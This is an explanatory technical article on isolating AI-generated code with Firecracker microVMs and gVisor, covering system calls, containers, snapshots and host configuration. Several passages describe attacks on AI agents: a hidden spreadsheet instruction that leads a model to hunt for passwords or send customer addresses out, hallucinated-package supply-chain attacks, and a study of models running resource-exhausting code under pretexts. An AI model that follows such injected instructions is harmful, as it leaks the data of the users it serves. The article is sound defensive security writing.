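# Firecracker microVMs and gVisor as sandboxes for AI-generated code, and the growth of E2B

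## Why AI-generated code is run in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change or reach outside it. Engineers use sandboxes for untrusted code, which they must assume to be hostile or faulty. AI agents, which are language models set up to work through a task in steps, now produce a lot of it because they write programs and run them before anyone has read them. Firecracker and gVisor are two open-source systems for building such sandboxes. Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, gives each sandbox its own small virtual machine. gVisor, from Google, places a second operating-system kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the code and the machine. Demand has grown quickly, and E2B, which rents sandboxes to developers of AI agents, reported that its sandbox starts rose from about 40,000 a month in March 2024 to about 15 million a month one year later.

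### One request, step by step

A user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks a chatbot which region grew fastest. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the manual for the service that runs code for the company's Claude models, describes the steps that follow. The application uploads the file and attaches it to the user's message. Claude writes a short Python script and issues a command to run it. Anthropic's servers run the script in a sandbox and return its output, any error messages, and a number that is zero if the script succeeded. Claude reads these results and writes its answer, perhaps with a chart. This all happens within one request, so nobody looks at the script before it runs. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a service that works the same way. The model there can keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it works, so one question may produce several programs.

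If someone other than the user wrote part of the file, a cell could contain instructions for the model, such as to look for passwords. This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks it as the primary threat to coding agents and includes malicious code repositories and their change histories among its sources.

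The model then writes the script, and it can make mistakes. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025), which describes a system much like the one in this example, warns that generated code could accidentally overwrite files, exhaust memory or leak private data.

All of that can happen without an attacker. More is at risk on a developer's own computer, where *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives the examples of an unintended `rm -rf` (the command that deletes a folder and everything in it) and access to an SSH key (a credential used to log in to other machines).

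If the script needs a library that the sandbox lacks, the model may add a command to install one, and models sometimes invent package names. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) describes how an attacker can find nonexistent names that a model often produces, publish a malicious package under one of them, and wait for an install command to fetch it. The scenario concerns Go packages and assumes that the user runs whatever the model proposes. That is a strong assumption about a person, but it holds by design for an agent that executes its own commands. Anthropic prevents this attack by giving the sandbox no internet access, and the pre-installed libraries are enough for a spreadsheet. Working without a network is harder for coding agents, since much of their work depends on package registries.

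The user may also be the attacker. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, sent 1,260 prompts to seven OpenAI and Google models with hosted code interpreters, each prompt asking for code that would use up processor time, memory or disk space. The models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, refused between 0.5% and 7.1% of the prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often but still carried out 70.2% of the tasks. All but 60 of the prompts came with a plausible pretext, such as calibrating test servers. An honest engineer might ask for the same thing, so a model that refused every such prompt would get in the way of legitimate work. It is better to set resource limits in the sandbox, where they apply whatever the reason for the request.

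Finally, the output returns to the model, along with anything the script has read. The sentence hidden in the cell may not reach the model until the script prints the first rows of the table.

NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, advises treating all model-written code as untrusted and containing it when it runs. The team considers it insufficient to filter the code beforehand, because attackers can word prompts to evade the filter or misuse library functions that the filter allows.

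### Processes, system calls and privilege

Containing a program means controlling how it interacts with the kernel, the core of an operating system, which manages memory, files, devices and processes. A process is a running program with its own memory. The processor runs the kernel in a privileged mode and ordinary processes in a restricted one, called user mode, where they can calculate but cannot operate the disk or the network card. To use either one, a process must make a request to the kernel, called a system call, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes as the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel.

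In the spreadsheet example, the line of Python that loads the file eventually calls a function in the system's C library. That function copies its arguments into the processor's registers and switches to the kernel, which decides whether the process may open the file. O'Reilly's *System Calls* explains that this arrangement makes the system much more secure, because the kernel can check a request before trying to satisfy it.

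The check depends on the process's privileges, which on Linux come mainly from the user account it runs under. Processes run by root, the administrator's account, pass almost every check. NVIDIA points out that an agent on a laptop usually runs commands with all the permissions of the laptop's owner. The kernel will therefore let a generated script open the owner's SSH key, just as it would let the owner.

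A process with few privileges can gain more by exploiting a flaw in the kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* describes how such an attack typically works. The program opens some combination of files and sockets, passes malformed arguments, and runs several threads at once to reach the kernel while its internal data is inconsistent. In attacks on the Dirty Cow flaw in Linux, for example, several threads raced one another while the kernel prepared a new page of memory, and the attacker gained control of a page that belonged to the system. The interfaces through which hostile code could exploit a flaw are together called the attack surface, and system calls make up much of it for an ordinary Linux process.

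### What a Linux container isolates

The host is the machine that runs the sandboxes. A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel isolates from the rest of the machine. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) lists the kernel features that provide this isolation: namespaces, cgroups, seccomp filters and chroot, which confines a process to one part of the file tree.

Namespaces control what a process can see. Each one gives the processes inside it what appears to be their own copy of a system-wide resource. The Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. In a process-ID namespace, the spreadsheet script sees only its own container's processes. A network namespace gives it separate network devices and ports, and a mount namespace gives it a separate arrangement of file systems. Some resources have no namespace, so every container on a host shares the same date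 and time and the same kernel keyring, which stores cryptographic keys.

Control groups, or cgroups, are a Linux kernel feature for limiting the resources that processes use. According to *cgroups(7)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, the kernel sorts processes into a hierarchy of groups, then limits and monitors each group's use of memory, processor time and other resources. Anthropic's sandbox has 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and one processor, and cgroups can impose memory and processor limits like these.

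A seccomp filter restricts which system calls a process may make, and with which arguments. Agache and colleagues consider it the most important security boundary of a container. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, applies a default filter that blocks about 44 of the more than 300 system calls in Linux. The filter blocks calls that change the clock or use the keyring, because namespaces do not isolate them. It also blocks io_uring, an interface for fast input and output, because attackers could use flaws in it to break out of containers.

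That still leaves more than 250 system calls open, and the host kernel executes them directly for every container on the machine. A serious flaw in any of that kernel code can let code in a container escape to the host. A stricter filter would help, but it would also break programs. Agache and colleagues report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 distinct system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04, a 2015 version of Linux, needs 224.

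The larger figure comes from *A Study of Modern Linux API Usage and Compatibility* (Tsai, Jain and colleagues, 2016), which analyzed the compiled programs in 30,976 software packages and weighted the results by survey data from about 2.9 million installations. Of the 320 system calls Linux then had, 224 were necessary to at least one program on every installation. The count covers all the programs on a computer, so no single program needs all 224, and a sandbox used only for spreadsheets could work with fewer. A platform for agents can rarely be restricted in this way, because its operators cannot predict what code the model will write.

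Blocking rarely used calls with a filter removes more of the risk than these counts suggest, because research cited by Agache and colleagues found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code paths. Filters are of little use against the remaining flaws, which are in code that ordinary programs need. When Amazon built Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, it kept different customers in separate virtual machines because containers did not isolate them strongly enough, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020).

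Hardware virtualization moves the security boundary away from the system call. Processor features such as Intel's VT-x let one host run several virtual machines, each with its own virtual hardware, page tables (the maps from a program's memory addresses to physical memory) and kernel. A script inside a virtual machine, or guest, makes its system calls to the guest kernel. That kernel can offer the full set of calls because the design already treats it as untrusted. An attacker who takes it over controls only that virtual machine. To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in the processor, in KVM (the part of Linux that runs virtual machines) or in the virtual machine monitor (the host program that sets up the machine and emulates its devices). KVM and the monitor can contain a lot of code to attack. QEMU, a long-established monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines, and KVM adds another 120,000.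 Each guest also uses memory for its own kernel, and a conventional virtual machine takes seconds to start. Firecracker reduces this overhead by leaving out nearly all the emulated devices, while gVisor runs without a guest kernel and handles the system calls itself.

Product names don't reliably indicate which sandboxing method a platform uses. Anthropic and OpenAI both call their sandbox a container, but OpenAI defines its container as a fully sandboxed virtual machine.

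### Four questions to ask of any sandbox

The dangers in the spreadsheet example differ in kind, and a sandbox can be good against one and useless against another. Four questions keep them apart:

1. Can the code take over the host?
2. Can it reach another customer's sandbox?
3. Can it exhaust resources that others share?
4. Can it misuse the data and access that it received for its task?

Code that controls the host can read every sandbox on it and deprive them all of resources, but one customer's data can also leak to another without a host takeover. Agache and colleagues require that a workload can neither access nor infer its neighbours' data, and they point to past flaws in /proc, a set of files through which Linux publishes information about running processes. Data can also leak through hardware. Programs on the same processor share caches and other internal parts, and an attacker can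 sometimes deduce a neighbour's secrets from small differences in timing. gVisor offers little protection of its own against such side channels and relies on the host for it. Virtual machines are exposed to them too.

Code can exhaust a machine's resources without exploiting a flaw. A loop that keeps allocating memory uses system calls as intended, but without a cap it slows or stops everything else on the machine, which cloud engineers call the noisy neighbour problem. Preventing this requires a firm limit on each sandbox, set through cgroups or the fixed size of a virtual machine. gVisor also relies on the host's cgroups for this.

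Isolation therefore protects against takeover, leaks between customers and resource exhaustion, though how well depends on the design. It does not prevent misuse, in which a script does harm using only the access it was given. Suppose the spreadsheet contains customers' home addresses. The platform put the file in the sandbox so that the script could read it. If a hidden instruction leads the model to send the addresses to a stranger's website, the script only opens a file and makes a network connection, as legitimate scripts routinely do. Stronger isolation would not stop this, because the script does not exploit a kernel flaw.

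Wang and Zheng attribute the danger to the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. They argue that confining a single process cannot separate the three, because a legitimate step often needs all of them. They propose splitting the task into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never sees that content. Anthropic's sandbox has no network access, which prevents a script from sending data out directly. But the script's output still goes back to the model, and an application can give that model other tools that communicate with the outside.

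Many real deployments also fall short on access. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports four recurring failures that NVIDIA's red team found while assessing AI agents over six months: weak access control, tools that allow arbitrary code execution, no control over egress (the network traffic that leaves the sandbox), and secrets stored in plain text. Isolation can contain the arbitrary code, but a script inside a virtual machine can read a password in a plain-text file there as easily as it could on a laptop.

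## Firecracker: a virtual machine with few devices

AWS wrote Firecracker for Lambda, where customers pay for their programs, called functions, only while they run. In Lambda's first design, each customer's virtual machines held many functions, each in its own Linux container. Code that escaped from a container could therefore reach only the same customer's other functions. Agache and colleagues write that AWS was unhappy with this design because it still had to choose between strict system-call filters and compatibility for the containers, and because the virtual machines came in fixed sizes that were hard to fill. A customer with one small function could tie up memory that nobody else could use.

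Giving every function its own virtual machine would have solved the security problem, but it was practical only if each machine added very little overhead. Servers at the time had up to 1 TB of memory and the smallest functions used 128 MB, so about 8,000 of them could fill one server. The team aimed for an overhead of 10%, or about 13 MB for a function of that size. In the team's tests, QEMU needed about 131 MB per virtual machine, more than the smallest functions themselves used.

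Some lighter designs run code from different customers in a single process and rely on a language runtime, such as the V8 JavaScript engine, to keep customers apart. Others boot a unikernel, which combines one application with only the operating-system parts it needs. AWS rejected both because Lambda accepts any Linux program without changes. Platforms for agents have the same requirement, since agents call ordinary command-line tools and install packages that contain compiled code.

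### What AWS kept and what it removed

The team kept KVM and replaced QEMU. It started from crosvm, the monitor Google wrote for Chrome OS, and mostly deleted code, including the USB and graphics drivers and the support for sharing files with the guest. By 2020 Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU. AWS decided in 2017 to write Firecracker in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

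The line counts understate how much code an attacker can search for flaws. Firecracker leaves scheduling, memory management and much of the networking to the host's Linux kernel, which includes KVM, so the total is far more than 50,000 lines. Agache and colleagues accept this, arguing that a good scheduler can take decades to get right and that AWS's operators already know how to run Linux.

Each microVM is one ordinary process on the host. An operator can list them all with `ps` and stop one with `kill`, and a guest that crashes its Firecracker process stops only its own microVM. According to Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, one thread in that process receives instructions through a socket file on the host, another emulates the devices, and the rest run the guest's virtual processors. To start a microVM, the host's software tells Firecracker which kernel to boot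 and which file to use as the disk, then sends the instruction `InstanceStart`.

This simplicity limits what Firecracker can do. The 2020 version has no BIOS, cannot boot Windows and cannot move a running virtual machine to another host. It also cannot run software that needs special hardware, such as a graphics processor. These limits rarely matter for a sandbox that runs Python scripts on Linux.

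### One disk read, boundary by boundary

Suppose the script from the spreadsheet example runs in a microVM whose disk is a file on the host. When the script reads the spreadsheet, the following happens:

1. The script makes a `read` system call, and the processor switches to the guest kernel. This crosses the boundary between the program and the guest kernel. The host's safety does not depend on it.
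2. The guest kernel looks in its page cache, where it keeps recently used file data. If the data is there, the read ends here and the host takes no part in it.
3. Otherwise, the guest kernel works out which blocks of the disk hold the data. Its disk driver puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory and writes to a notification register on the virtual disk.
4. That write makes the processor stop running the guest and hand control to KVM. This crosses the boundary between guest and host, which the hardware enforces. KVM then alerts the Firecracker process.
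5. Firecracker reads the request from the guest's memory, checks it, and converts the block numbers into a position in the file on the host.
6. Firecracker makes its own system call to read that part of the file. This crosses the boundary between the Firecracker process and the host kernel, where a seccomp filter rejects any call that is not on a short list.
7. The host kernel copies the data into the guest's memory. Firecracker marks the request as complete and sends the guest a virtual interrupt, and the guest kernel passes the data to the script.

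The request in step 3 follows virtio, an open standard for devices that exist only in software. As Amazon Science explains, the guest's driver is written to work with a virtual device. The driver can describe the whole read in one request, and Firecracker does not have to imitate every register of a real disk controller.

An attacker who controls the guest kernel has two main ways to attack the host. Exploiting a flaw in Firecracker's device code would give the attacker control of a process with few privileges, but the attacker would still have to get past the host kernel. A flaw in KVM would be worse, because KVM runs inside the host kernel and the seccomp filter in step 6 would not help.

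*On-demand Container Loading in AWS Lambda* (Brooker, Danilov and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate virtual disk, with data supplied by a helper process for each function, called the local agent. Customers can upload images of up to 10 GiB, and Lambda can start 15,000 containers a second for a single customer. At those limits, copying every image in full would mean moving 150,000 GiB a second. Most of that copying would be wasted, because containers need on average only 6.4% of their data at startup, according to research the paper cites. The local agent therefore fetches 512 KiB pieces when the guest requests them, from a cache on the same server or from remote storage.

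Many guests can share one copy of a piece because the shared copy never changes. The agent stores each guest's own writes in a separate encrypted area. AWS encrypts each shared piece with a key derived from that piece's content, so two customers who build on the same base image produce identical encrypted data. AWS encrypts each image's list of keys with a key that belongs to the customer, so a server can read only the data of the functions that AWS has sent to it.

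### Blocks instead of files

Firecracker gives the guest a disk made of numbered blocks rather than a shared folder on the host. The guest kernel does all the file-system work, and the host only reads or writes the block ranges that the guest requests. A shared folder would be more convenient because both sides could see the same files, but the host would have to handle file names, permissions, links and locks on behalf of hostile code. File systems are large and complex, and Agache and colleagues chose blocks to keep that part of the host kernel out of the guest's reach.

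Brooker and colleagues kept to this choice even though it complicated loading container images. A container image is a stack of file archives, so the natural way to load it piece by piece is at the file level, as earlier systems did. The Lambda team instead converts each image into a single disk image when the customer creates the function. Creating a function is rare compared with running it, so the conversion adds little work overall.

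### A device list that has grown

In 2020 Firecracker emulated a network card, a disk, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU supported more than 40 devices. The device code was short enough for one person to review. The keyboard controller took fewer than 50 lines, the serial port about 250, and the virtio disk about 1,400. According to Firecracker's FAQ, the keyboard controller is used only to stop the microVM.

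The FAQ's longer, more recent list adds a balloon, which lets the host take back memory that a guest is not using, and vsock, a direct connection between guest and host that needs no network. Version 1.14.0, from December 2025, added a device that presents a file on the host as memory and another that adds memory to a running guest. Firecracker also has a source of random numbers. The 2020 design had no PCI, the standard bus through which computers find and connect devices, but Firecracker has offered it as an option since version 1.13.0, from 2025. Version 1.16.0, from June 2026, lets operators attach and remove PCI devices while the guest runs, though the developers still label this a preview.

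Adding devices to Firecracker has also added flaws. Version 1.16.0 fixed a flaw in the random-number device that let a guest make Firecracker allocate more host memory than the guest had supplied for the request. It also fixed a flaw in memory removal that could leave a running guest with access to memory that Firecracker considered freed. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the PCI code, which might have let an attacker with root privileges in the guest run code on the host. Brooker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AWS had formally verified its virtio code, meaning that engineers had mathematically proved properties of it. The PCI option came two years later, so their statement is not evidence that the PCI code was verified. An operator who leaves PCI off stays closer to the design that AWS described in 2020.

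A guest can also use up the host's time through its devices, because every request makes the host do work. Firecracker therefore limits the number of operations and the amount of data per second for each disk and network card, using a token bucket, a counter that refills at a steady rate. Each operation uses up tokens, and a guest that has run out must wait for more. A full bucket allows a short burst, and the operator can allow an extra one at startup so that the limits don't slow booting. Agache and colleagues put these limits in Firecracker because they do not trust the guest to limit itself. Version 1.16.0 extends rate limiting to the serial port's output, which a guest could otherwise use to flood the host with text.

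### The jailer

AWS also planned for a guest taking over its Firecracker process. A separate program, the jailer, starts Firecracker inside a sandbox made from the container features described earlier. The jailer confines the process to a folder that holds little more than the Firecracker program and the microVM's files, gives it its own process-ID and network namespaces, and drops its privileges. This container is much more restrictive than a general-purpose one because it always runs the same program, whose needs are known.

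In 2020, Firecracker's system-call filter allowed 24 system calls, each with checks on its arguments, and 30 ioctls, 22 of them for KVM. An ioctl is a command that a program sends to a device through a single general-purpose system call. QEMU can need as many as 270 system calls, and Docker's default filter lets the untrusted program itself make more than 250.

The jailer originally applied the filter, but Firecracker now filters its own calls by default, according to its *Production Host Setup Recommendations*. It uses a separate filter for each kind of thread. The thread that runs the guest's processor, for example, does not need the calls that serve the control socket. The new devices and filters make the counts of 24 and 30 out of date, but Firecracker still aims to permit only a short list of calls. The jailer is still a separate program that operators must choose to use. Firecracker's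 getting-started guide omits it for simplicity but warns that production systems should include it.

### Boot targets and the size of the pool

Agache and colleagues report that a microVM boots in under 125 ms and adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead, and that a single host can create up to 150 microVMs a second.

Firecracker's specification gives the test conditions for the 125 ms boot time and the 5 MiB memory overhead. The guest has 2 virtual processors, 256 MiB of memory and a kernel tuned for Firecracker. The boot time runs from when Firecracker receives `InstanceStart` to when the guest kernel launches its first program, so it excludes starting and configuring Firecracker and starting Python in the guest. The 5 MiB cover only Firecracker's own threads, so the guest kernel's memory comes on top. The standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel took about 900 ms longer to boot than the tuned one in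 the Firecracker team's tests, partly because it kept probing for old devices that Firecracker does not emulate. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) reports that booting in Lambda took about 200 ms with network setup and a few background programs.

Even 125 ms is too long when a user is waiting, so each Lambda server keeps a small pool of microVMs that have already booted. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number needed. If *λ* is the rate at which items enter a system and *W* is the average time each one spends there, the average number inside is

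*L* = *λW*.

Here the items are replacements. Whenever Lambda takes a microVM from the pool, it starts to boot another. With 8 creations a second and 0.125 seconds for each,

*L* = 8 × 0.125 = 1,

so on average one replacement is booting at any moment, and one microVM in the pool covers it. At the maximum of 150 a second, about 19 would be booting at once.

The result is an average, and a real pool has to be larger because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive independently, the number of replacements under way follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. A pool of one is then empty 63% of the time (1 − 1/*e*), while a pool of five is empty about 0.4% of the time. Slower boots would require a larger pool. If each boot took 3 seconds, as it might with a conventional virtual machine, the average at the same rate would be 24, and every machine in the pool would occupy memory that AWS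 could not sell.

### How Lambda uses its microVMs

A Lambda server runs hundreds or thousands of microVMs, each reserved for one function of one customer. Lambda reuses each microVM for later requests to the same function, one at a time, for up to 12 hours. Agache and colleagues demonstrate this with a function that adds one to a counter, and the count carries over from one request to the next.

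This reuse is a hazard for AI-generated code. If one function ran scripts for all of an application's users, a file left by one user's script could still be there when the next user's script ran. The hardware boundary would separate the application from AWS's other customers, but not the application's users from one another.

AWS addressed this gap on June 22, 2026, when it launched Lambda MicroVMs for code written by users or AI systems. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* describes a separate microVM for each user or session, which can run for up to 8 hours in total and have up to 16 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and 32 GB of disk. Before the launch, developers who wanted the same arrangement on Firecracker had to build and operate it themselves or rent it from a company such as E2B.

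Lambda's size is the best evidence that the design works in practice. In 2020 it handled trillions of requests a month for hundreds of thousands of customers. By 2023 it had more than a million customers, and in 2026 AWS reported over 15 trillion invocations (runs of a function) a month, or nearly 6 million a second. Lambda reuses its microVMs, so it must start far fewer microVMs than that, and AWS's total is not directly comparable to a count of sandbox starts.

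The economics depend on functions being idle at different times. An idle microVM still holds memory, which makes up roughly 40% of a server's cost, but other guests can use its processor time. AWS therefore promises its customers more resources than a server has. It tested ratios above 20 to 1 and used ratios of up to 10 to 1 in production. As a server runs more unrelated workloads, the spare capacity it needs relative to its average load shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so a hundred workloads need about a tenth of the percentage margin that one does.

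Agents partly fit this pattern. A sandbox is idle while the language model generates the next step, and different users' agents are idle at different times. But the saving holds only for unrelated workloads. AWS also suggests its new service for reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model through repeated attempts at tasks, each in a fresh sandbox. Thousands of these sandboxes may start together and do the same work, so for capacity planning they behave like one very large workload.

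### Snapshots

A pool hides boot time, but a pooled microVM does not yet contain the customer's program. Loading and preparing that program can take far longer than booting. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* reports that this takes 20 ms for a small compiled program and up to 60 seconds for some others. Most of the time is spent running the program's startup code; downloading 250 MB takes only about 80 ms on Lambda's network.

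With a snapshot, users do not have to wait for this work. The platform boots a microVM once, loads the program and its libraries, and pauses the machine. Firecracker then saves the contents of memory and the state of the processors and devices, and the platform keeps a matching copy of the disk. To start a new sandbox, a fresh Firecracker process loads the saved state, and the guest continues from where it stopped. Restoring took as little as 4 ms in the team's experiments, because Firecracker does not have to read all the saved memory first. It can load each page when the guest first uses it, though that first access is then slower.

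This would let the spreadsheet sandbox start with Python running and the data libraries loaded. The platform can also suspend a sandbox while the user is away. In AWS's demonstration, a microVM suspends after 15 minutes without requests and resumes at the next one, with its memory and disk intact, so the agent does not have to reload the file or repeat its calculations.

An agent can also return to an earlier point after a mistake, or try several approaches from the same state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how E2B, which builds its sandboxes on Firecracker, lets an application save a running sandbox and start any number of new ones from the saved state. An agent could clean a messy spreadsheet once, save the sandbox, and test three different analyses in three copies. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system that saves processes instead of whole microVMs, shows that checkpoints need not slow the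 agent down. It takes them while the agent waits for the model's reply and the sandbox is idle. When memory is short, it can also skip the checkpoint after commands that only read files, because repeating them is harmless.

Restoring a sandbox does not undo anything that happened outside it. If the agent sent an email or changed a remote database before it failed, the effect remains, but the restored agent has no memory of the action and may repeat it. Applications need their own record of such actions.

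### Clones that share random numbers

Starting many sandboxes from one snapshot creates a subtler danger, because they will produce the same "random" numbers. Computers produce most random numbers with a generator, which calculates a long, unpredictable sequence from a secret value called the seed. The generator's current state is in memory, so the snapshot includes it, and every sandbox restored from that snapshot continues the same sequence.

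If a platform starts every customer's sandbox from one snapshot and each sandbox then creates an encryption key, all the customers could get the same key unless each sandbox receives new randomness. An attacker could rent a sandbox, read its key and use it against the other customers without escaping their own sandbox. Many programs also label database records with random identifiers that they assume are unique, and duplicates can corrupt data. Some common encryption methods fail if a program uses the same key twice with the same starting value. Because of these risks, Firecracker's developers kept snapshots in preview for a time and advised against using them in production without a way to keep clones unique.

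Part of the solution is to tell the guest kernel that it has been cloned. When Firecracker restores a snapshot, it writes a new random 16-byte identifier into the guest's memory and notifies the guest. Linux mixes the identifier into its random number generator, and from then on the clones produce different numbers. According to Firecracker's documentation, Linux has supported this mechanism, called VMGenID, since version 5.18 on machines that describe their hardware through ACPI, as most Intel and AMD machines do, and since version 6.10 on those that use DeviceTree, which is common on ARM. Before Firecracker 1.16.0, its virtual device for VMGenID had an incorrect identifier, so guest kernels older than 6.10 could not connect to it correctly. AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) describes the mechanism as "slightly racy", because a program may ask for a random number in the short time before the guest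 handles the notification.

For speed, programs often keep their own random number generator, which they seed once from the kernel and then use for a long time. Python's ordinary `random` module works this way. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* warns that these generators have the same problem as the kernel's and that Firecracker does not aim to fix them. If the snapshot contains a running Python process that has already loaded `random`, a simulation may draw the same sample in every clone, with no sign of it in the output.

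*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* explains that a restored VM can still be insecure even if the platform reseeds the kernel and the customer uses a secure random number generator. The paper proposes that programs mark the memory holding a generator's state so that Linux erases it before the snapshot. A program that finds this memory blank after the restore then fetches a new seed. Because the memory is erased before the snapshot, erasing it doesn't add to the user's wait. Programs could also mark memory that holds passwords to keep them out of the saved file. The plan's weakness is that every library with its own generator has to adopt it.

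AWS currently leaves much of the work to developers. Its *Working with snapshots* tells them to create identifiers and secrets only after a microVM has started, to replace any that already exist, and to use libraries that take their randomness from the kernel. AWS also supplies a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, modified to be safe to snapshot. A model that writes code inside a running sandbox is unlikely to know that the sandbox is a clone, so the platform's developers have to follow these rules when they prepare the image.

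### What the operator must still do

Firecracker protects the host only if the operator configures the host well. Side channels are the clearest case. Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues, in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*, point out that Firecracker offers no direct protection against them and relies on the host. Firecracker's setup guide asks operators to change several settings:

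- Turn off simultaneous multithreading, which runs two threads on one processor core and lets them share its caches.
- Turn off same-page merging, in which the host keeps one copy of memory pages that are identical in different guests. A guest can sometimes tell from timing whether a neighbour has a particular page.
- Check that kernel page-table isolation is on, so that the processor cannot leak kernel memory through the Meltdown flaw.

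These settings reduce performance or use more memory. Agache and colleagues consider them necessary in a public cloud, but accept that operators who face less risk may leave some out. An operator who rents sandboxes to strangers faces the same risks as a public cloud.

Operators must also set limits on processor time and memory, which Firecracker's rate limiters do not cover. The jailer can place each microVM in a cgroup, but Weissman and colleagues note that Firecracker comes with no cgroup rules.

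Operators must keep patching the host, because every microVM on a machine depends on the same host kernel and KVM. AWS shuts down its Lambda servers and starts new ones from an updated image instead of updating them in place, which is practical because no Lambda microVM lasts longer than 12 hours. This is harder on a platform with long-lived sandboxes, where the operator must suspend or end users' sessions before replacing a machine. Snapshots need updating too, because each contains the guest kernel as it was when the platform took the snapshot, and every sandbox started from an old one runs an unpatched guest kernel.

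The operator decides what a microVM can reach over the network. Firecracker connects the guest's network card to a virtual interface on the host, and the host's routing and firewall rules determine where the traffic goes. The firewall rules in Firecracker's getting-started guide, which is for demonstrations only, accept all traffic that the guest sends out through the host's network card. A script in a microVM set up this way could reach any website or try to connect to other machines on the operator's internal network. For untrusted code, the operator should block outgoing traffic by default and open only the destinations that the task needs, such as a package registry.

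## gVisor: a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program

Firecracker gives untrusted code a complete Linux kernel and isolates the whole virtual machine. gVisor instead replaces the kernel for everything inside the sandbox with the Sentry, a program Google's engineers wrote that the host treats like any other application. When a script makes a system call, the Sentry receives it and carries it out with its own code. gVisor's overview compares the Sentry to a guest kernel and a virtual machine monitor merged into one program.

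Google released gVisor as open source in 2018. In October 2026, its developers announced on the gVisor blog that they were donating the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Operators run gVisor with the `runsc` command. Docker and Kubernetes (a system for running containers on many machines) can use `runsc` in place of `runc`, the program that normally starts Linux containers, without changes to the container images.

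gVisor's developers designed it to defend against the attack described earlier, in which a program exploits a kernel flaw through system calls. Under its security model, the host kernel never carries out the sandboxed program's system calls, and the Sentry can make only a restricted set of its own. The developers restrict the Sentry because they expect some attackers to compromise it. According to Google Cloud, the threat model assumes that a malicious container can take over gVisor's kernel, and the design must still keep that container from reaching the host and other workloads.

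### The same file read, step by step

Suppose the spreadsheet is in a host folder that the platform has made available to the sandbox, and gVisor runs with its default settings. The script has already opened the file. When it reads the contents, the following happens:

1. The script makes a `read` system call, and the processor switches to the host kernel, as it would for any process. A seccomp filter stops the call before the kernel acts on it, and the kernel sends the script's thread a signal called `SIGSYS`.
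2. The signal starts a small handler that gVisor has placed in the script's process. The handler puts the request in memory that it shares with the Sentry.
3. The Sentry looks up the file in its own records and checks the request. If the file exists only inside the sandbox, as files in `/tmp` often do, the Sentry supplies the data from the sandbox's memory and skips the next two steps.
4. For a file on the host, the Sentry uses a file descriptor, the number by which a process refers to a file it has open. It makes a `read` call of its own on that descriptor.
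5. Another seccomp filter checks the Sentry's call. The host kernel then supplies the data from the disk or from its page cache.
6. The Sentry places the data in the script's memory, writes the result into the script's saved registers, and lets the script continue.

The host call in step 4 is a new one. The Sentry chooses both the call and its arguments, so the script cannot pass a malformed argument through to the host. Firecracker's monitor also makes its own `read` call on the host, but it reads numbered blocks of a disk. gVisor works with individual files, so it relies more on the host's file-system code.

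Many calls never reach step 4. gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives the example of `getpid`, which returns a process's ID number. The Sentry answers from its own table of the sandbox's processes, without a host call. These processes don't appear in the host's process list. When one process in the sandbox asks for data from another and has to wait, the Sentry may make a different host call, `futex`, which puts a thread to sleep until another wakes it. The script's calls and the host calls therefore don't match one to one.

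Because the Sentry never passes a call through, gVisor must reimplement every Linux feature that a program uses. This protects the host, since an independent implementation is unlikely to contain the same flaw as Linux, but any feature that has not been reimplemented is unavailable. One example is io_uring, the fast input and output interface that Docker's filter blocks. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), which compared five sandbox products, found that when a program tries to set up io_uring, the Sentry returns an error meaning that the call does not exist.

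### How gVisor catches system calls

gVisor calls the component that catches system calls a platform, and it has had three.

The oldest platform, ptrace, uses a Linux facility made for debuggers. The kernel stops the process at each system call and hands control to the Sentry, which handles the call and writes the result into the process's registers. Older sandboxes also used ptrace, but they inspected each call and then let it continue into the kernel, so another thread could change the arguments after the check. gVisor prevents this by never letting the original call continue. But switching between the process and the Sentry for every call was slow, and the developers no longer support this platform.

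Systrap, the platform in the steps above, replaced ptrace as the default in mid-2023. gVisor's *The systrap platform* describes how it works. The script runs in a "stub thread", whose filter traps all the script's system calls. When the kernel delivers a signal, it saves the thread's registers on a stack that gVisor has placed in memory shared with the Sentry. The Sentry can therefore read the call's arguments and write its result without having the kernel copy them. Systrap uses the same method for page faults, which occur when a program touches memory that is not yet available.

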